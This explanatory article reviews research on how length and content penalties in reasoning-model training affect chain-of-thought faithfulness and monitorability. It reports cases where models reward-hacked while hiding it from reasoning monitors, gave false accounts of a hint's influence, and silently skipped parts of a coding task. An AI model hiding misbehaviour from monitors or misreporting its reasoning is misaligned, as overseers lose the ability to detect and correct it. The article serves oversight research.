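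The group penalty keeps pushing responses to get shorter, however short they already are. Because it rescales lengths by the range within the group, responses of 40, 100 and 160 tokens would earn the same rewards as responses of 400, 1,000 and 1,600. Arora and Zanette's formula has the same property. They rescale for a good reason, to avoid punishing long reasoning on hard problems, and they keep α below 1 so that any correct response beats any wrong one. They also prove that, in an idealised setting, the best model under their formula always gives the shortest correct response, so it would leave out any sentence that only a monitor needs.

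The methods also treat wrong answers differently. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* cites evidence that charging only correct answers for length can make training more stable.

### Predicting what the model will do next

Lewis-Lim and colleagues applied the three methods to three open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B. They used the target method with budgets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which gives five variants of each model, or 15 in all. They trained the models on 2,223 competition maths problems and tested them on other subjects. The shorter reasoning carried over to general-knowledge questions.

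Nobody can observe directly whether a chain of thought matches the computation inside the model. Lewis-Lim and colleagues therefore measured faithfulness by whether the reasoning helps someone predict the model's other answers. For example, a model reads a patient's records and decides whether the patient has diabetes. A second model, the predictor, sees that answer and must guess what the first model will answer for a similar patient, who might differ only in having a higher genetic risk. The predictor guesses once without the first model's reasoning and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the reasoning provides:

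faithfulness = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without)/(1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the reasoning and 80% with it, the score is 0.1/0.3, or 33%. The researchers pooled the guesses of three predictor models across seven datasets. Six involve predictions about people, such as who will leave a job or respond to a bank's marketing, and the seventh involves choosing whom a self-driving car should spare.

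The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. The target method shortened Olmo3-7B's reasoning by about 70% and cut its score from 38.4% to around 21%. The group penalty shortened Qwen3-4B's reasoning by 75% and lowered its score from 32.7% to 23.0%.

The exceptions suggest that shorter reasoning doesn't always leave out more useful information. The hard limit cut 42% of the tokens on Qwen3-8B and 29% on Olmo3-7B without lowering faithfulness. The group penalty cut 65% on Qwen3-8B and raised the score from 29.8% to 33.1%, although the same penalty had reduced it on Qwen3-4B. In those cases, at least, the original reasoning used far more tokens than the predictors needed.

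### Inconsistent answers

Inconsistent answers to the same question limit how well any explanation can predict what a model will say. To measure that limit, Lewis-Lim and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and scored an ideal predictor that always guesses the most common one.

Small changes in consistency have a large effect on the highest possible score. For the predictor that is right 70% of the time without the reasoning, the highest possible score is 0.2/0.3, or 67%, if the model gives its most common answer 90% of the time. If consistency drops to 85%, the highest possible score drops to 50%, even if the reasoning hasn't changed. In the experiments, consistency fell by 1 to 9 points in the settings where faithfulness fell, and the highest possible score fell by as much as 26 points.

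Across the 15 settings, the change in faithfulness had a correlation of 0.87 with the change in consistency, but only 0.46 with the change in length. Olmo3-7B with the 3,000-token budget wrote almost three times as much as Qwen3-8B with the group penalty, yet its faithfulness fell by 18 points while Qwen3-8B's rose. The 0.87 correlation is partly built into the measure, since consistency sets the ceiling for the faithfulness score. But the lower ceiling accounted for over half the loss in most of the settings where faithfulness fell, which is more direct evidence of the link.

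The clearest case is in the diabetes data. Before training, Olmo3-7B diagnosed diabetes in every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and in only 1% of the others, and it named glucose as the deciding factor in its reasoning. After training with the 1,000-token target, it diagnosed diabetes in 91% of attempts for patients in the diabetic range, about half for those with slightly raised glucose and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its consistency fell from 99.4% to 83.5% and its faithfulness score from 76.7% to 11.8%. Its reasoning still presented raised glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer followed it reliably.

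Either way, the reasoning is less useful to someone who relies on it to anticipate the model's decisions. The cause matters to a developer, though, because asking the model for longer explanations won't help if they were already adequate. Length pressure may also not account for all of the lost consistency. Each trained model is compared with the original, so part of the loss could come from extra training on maths.

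Training sometimes had the opposite effect. On the bank marketing data, the target method raised Qwen3-4B's consistency from 74.7% to between 83% and 85%, and its faithfulness rose by about 20 points.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also looked separately at pairs of inputs where the model changed its answer, and found a loss that the averages obscure. Even before training, seeing the reasoning made the predictors 2 to 3 points less accurate on these pairs. In one example, Olmo3-7B dismissed a patient's low genetic risk and named glucose as the main factor, so all three predictors expected the same answer for a patient who differed only in having medium risk, but the model changed its answer. After training, seeing the reasoning lowered the predictors' accuracy by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings. These pairs contribute little to the average, but they are important to an auditor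 who wants to know what changes the model's decision.

### Can a monitor still detect an outside influence?

Monitorability is narrower than faithfulness because the monitor has to detect one particular thing. Lewis-Lim and colleagues followed a framework from Guan and colleagues (2025). They added something to the prompt that might sway the model and compared its answers with and without the addition. They also asked a monitor that saw only the reasoning whether the addition had influenced the answer.

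In simplified form, the score, called g-mean², is the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 95% scores about 0.86, and one that flags every answer scores zero. The full version also accounts for cases where a model gives the suggested answer for other reasons.

One test concerned sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The model advised a user whose views it could learn from a summary or infer from emails, chat messages or browsing history. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original, even when its reasoning was up to 70% shorter. The shortest chains of thought still began with a summary of the user's profile and connected the answer to the user's views. The trained models were no more sycophantic than the originals.

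The other test used 150 medical questions, each with an added sentence favouring a wrong option, such as a claim that most colleagues would choose it. Most trained models lost 0.1 or less, but with the 512-token target all three models lost more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

Length only partly explains the drop, though a shorter chain of thought does have less room to mention the colleagues. With the 512-token target, Olmo3-7B wrote longer reasoning than Qwen3-8B did under the hard limit, but scored 0.49 compared with Qwen3-8B's 0.83. The drop was more closely related to how much training had shortened a model's reasoning relative to its original length (a correlation of 0.68). A model cut from 3,000 tokens to 600 presumably has to leave out more than one cut from 1,000 to 600.

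Training made the suggestion's influence less visible in the reasoning in two ways. When Qwen3-8B gave the suggested wrong answer, the monitor judged that the reasoning had ignored the suggestion in 6% of cases before training and 40% after training with the 512-token target. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the suggestion but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion it had reached on clinical grounds. Such cases rose from 11% to 37%.

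Leaving out the colleagues' suggestion is a different failure from misdescribing its role. Reasoning that never mentions the colleagues may be accurate but incomplete, since any written account of a large computation leaves things out. The suggestion might have led the model to consider option C first and then find an argument that really did persuade it. Reasoning that presents the colleagues as mere confirmation, when they were the reason for the choice, is false. A length penalty would most naturally produce omissions, which a follow-up question might recover. The rise in false accounts on Qwen3-4B is more worrying, because they give a monitor that sees the suggestion a reason to dismiss it.

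Lewis-Lim and colleagues describe two earlier tests, which also had mixed results. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed this on toy tasks by penalizing reasoning longer than a threshold. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found that a penalty on the number of words had no consistent effect. Their models did learn to hack the reward while reasoning in Chinese, perhaps because a simple word count would miss most Chinese text, which has no spaces between words.

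### Two opposite results from the same models

The best-known test of faithfulness uses hints. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to one option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

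Anthropic used this test in 2025 and found that models often didn't acknowledge the hint. When the hint was information the model had supposedly obtained without authorisation, a Claude model acknowledged it 41% of the time and the Chinese model R1 19%. The unfaithful chains of thought were substantially longer on average than the faithful ones, so saving space doesn't explain the omissions. If longer reasoning tends to be less faithful, a length penalty might even help, but this finding compares responses from the same model, and training for brevity could change the model in other ways.

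Arora and Zanette reported that their length penalty made reasoning less faithful. In 2026, researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, repeated the test and reported that length penalties made reasoning more faithful. The two studies disagreed even about some of the same trained models, so differences in training can't fully explain the conflicting results.

Arora and Zanette searched the reasoning for keywords such as "Stanford" and "professor". The replication instead used a language model as a judge, which counted reasoning as faithful only if it presented the hint as a reason for the answer. The two methods give different results when a model mentions the professor's view, writes that it will think independently, and then gives the professor's answer anyway. A keyword search counts this reasoning as faithful because it mentions the professor. The judge counts it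 as unfaithful, which seems right, since the reasoning presents the answer as independent when the hint changed it.

A keyword search is also likely to score short reasoning lower just because it is short, since longer reasoning has more chances to mention the professor, whatever part the professor plays in the argument. In Arora and Zanette's models, the share of responses that openly relied on the hint rose with the strength of the penalty for every type of hint, whereas the keyword search had suggested the opposite.

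The position of the hint also made a large difference. The MATS researchers matched all but one of the original results within the margin of error, but only after trying the hint at the start, middle and end of the prompt. For their own experiments, they put the hint in the middle, where it changed the most answers.

Scoring only the answers that switched can also mislead, because training can change how many switch. Suppose 100 answers switch before training, and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 40 of them. After training, 200 switch, and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 120. Faithfulness has risen from 40% to 60%, but silent switches have also risen, from 60 to 80. A developer who wants to know how often users will be misled needs the number of silent switches.

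### Does shortening explain the improvement?

The MATS researchers also trained two models themselves on maths problems, Qwen3-4B and the eight-billion-parameter Nemotron-Nano, using Arora and Zanette's formula. They then tested the models on 5,000 general-knowledge questions with hints. Faithfulness rose roughly in line with how much training had shortened the models' reasoning on maths.

When the researchers sorted Qwen3-4B's responses by length and compared models within each length group, the models trained with a stronger penalty were still more faithful. This suggests that the penalty does more than make the model favor the kind of short response that the original model sometimes produced, which may always have been more faithful.

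They then estimated how much of the improvement the change in length could explain. They weighted the original model's faithfulness at each length by how often the trained model produced that length. For the strongest penalty, shorter responses left about 59% of the improvement unexplained.

The researchers didn't find out what caused the rest of the improvement. Models that often stop and reconsider, writing "wait", tended to be more faithful at a given length, but the penalty made models reconsider less often overall, so this can't easily explain the improvement. The researchers also asked the models afterwards whether the hint had been a significant influence, using both a direct question and a negated one to cancel any tendency to say yes. The trained model was more likely to admit that it had, even when reading the original model's reasoning instead of its own. The penalty seems to have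 changed something more general than how much the model writes.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of the medical test. In both tests, a sentence in the prompt favours one option and a judge decides whether the reasoning relied on it, but one group found an improvement and the other mostly small losses. Heavy compression alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the MATS researchers cut Qwen3-4B's output by about 85%, more than the roughly 70% cut that came with the sharp drop on medical questions. The type of penalty is a more likely reason, since the worst medical results came from a fixed target that penalizes every token above 512, however hard the question is. The two tests also use different scores, and g-mean² counts false alarms as well as missed influences.

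The improvement may also have a limit. In every version of Qwen3-4B, faithfulness peaked at about the same response length and was lower for shorter responses. A stronger penalty could make most responses shorter than that, but the researchers couldn't shorten the reasoning further without damaging the model's abilities.

### Shortcuts that the reasoning doesn't mention

Acknowledging a hint is only one thing a monitor might look for. The MATS researchers also examined whether a model trained to be brief cuts corners in its work.

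In one task, Qwen3-4B had to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained exactly one, "independant". The original model checked the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After training with a length penalty, its accuracy fell to 84%. In half of its failures, it checked a paragraph at a time and found no mistakes. It chose this method at the start of its reasoning, so the penalty had changed its plan as well as its wording. A monitor could at least see this shortcut, and prompting the model to work step by step restored the word-by-word check.

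The second task was harder to monitor. The model was instructed to move one function out of a block of code and return the whole block. The trained model moved the function correctly, but often left out everything after the function's original position. When the researchers rearranged the code so that a later part needed editing, the model included that part and its performance recovered. So it was skipping only text that it would have copied unchanged. A language model reading the chain of thought could not predict the omission, because the reasoning never mentioned it.

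The omission does little harm if the user still has the old code, and testing the output would catch it immediately. It matters here because the same length penalty that made reasoning more open about hints also produced a shortcut that the reasoning didn't mention.

Other behaviour changed less. On 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception, the trained models gave more short, flat refusals and fewer refusals with explanations, but the share of requests they complied with hardly changed. On ordinary conversations, a judge found no clear change in false statements, tone or the amount of information given.

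### Penalising what the reasoning contains

A length penalty is the same for every token, so it penalises an incriminating sentence no more than any other sentence of that length. A penalty on content, by contrast, can target exactly the text that a monitor reads. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for reasoning about reward hacking, it learned to hide its intent and kept hacking.

Google later applied such a penalty by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any released model, in which the penalty for reward hacking took the model's reasoning into account. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

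| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run.

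The first two rows show how misleading the reasoning had become. If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 by the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned hacks would have fallen from 89 to 80. A monitor that caught every open mention would have reported a 10% fall in hacking when hacking had risen by 26%. A cruder monitor that counted suspicious words would have reported a 61% fall.

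*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Such a rule is hard to keep. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI found that graders in some of its training runs could see the reasoning, and Anthropic had made the same mistake with models including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI argued that its mistake had not damaged monitorability, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis. A grader that can see the reasoning doesn't necessarily penalise candour, so the harm may depend on the grading criteria.

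Hiding the reasoning from the grader may not be enough either. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a 2025 research note on toy tasks, reports that penalising a model for mentioning a certain kind of cheating in its output also removed the mention from its reasoning, even though the penalty did not apply to the reasoning. In principle, penalising only the length of answers could likewise make a model's reasoning terser.

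### What can a detection rate show after this training?

The number of alarms that a monitor raises depends on how often the model misbehaves and on how often its reasoning reveals it. Suppose that a monitor catches every open mention of a hack and never raises a false alarm. Before training, the model hacks 10% of tasks and mentions 90% of the hacks, so the monitor flags 9% of tasks. After training it flags 6%. Each of these explanations fits:

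| Tasks hacked | Hacks mentioned | Tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 90% | 6% |
| 10% | 60% | 6% |
| 15% | 40% | 6% |

A developer can't tell from the alarm rate alone whether a model has improved or is hacking more and mentioning it less. With a penalty on content, the cases in the second and third rows are real possibilities, as the Google run showed. They are less likely with a moderate length penalty, but the results for the 512-token target mean a developer can't rule them out.

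Tests with planted hints avoid this problem because the researchers know which prompts contain a hint and can see which answers it changed. Their detection rates measure how often the reasoning reveals an influence, but only for the kinds of influence planted. With the 512-token target, Qwen3-4B kept its full score on sycophancy but lost more than a quarter of its score on medical suggestions. A developer who had run only the sycophancy test would have concluded that the shorter reasoning was just as easy to monitor. Neither test would have revealed the missing code, and neither covers agents that work for hours with tools, where monitors may matter most.

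When nobody planted the misbehaviour, a developer again has to check a random sample of finished work to estimate how often the model hacks. Dividing the rate of correct alarms by that estimate gives the share of hacks the monitor catches. Comparing this share before and after training with a length penalty shows whether the penalty has changed it.

A length penalty is easiest to justify when it is mild and the developer can afford such checks. Shorter reasoning takes less compute for the model to write and for a monitor to read, and a hard limit set above the usual length affects only the longest responses. A developer who gives up length penalties might instead save money in a worse way, such as by using a model that writes no reasoning.
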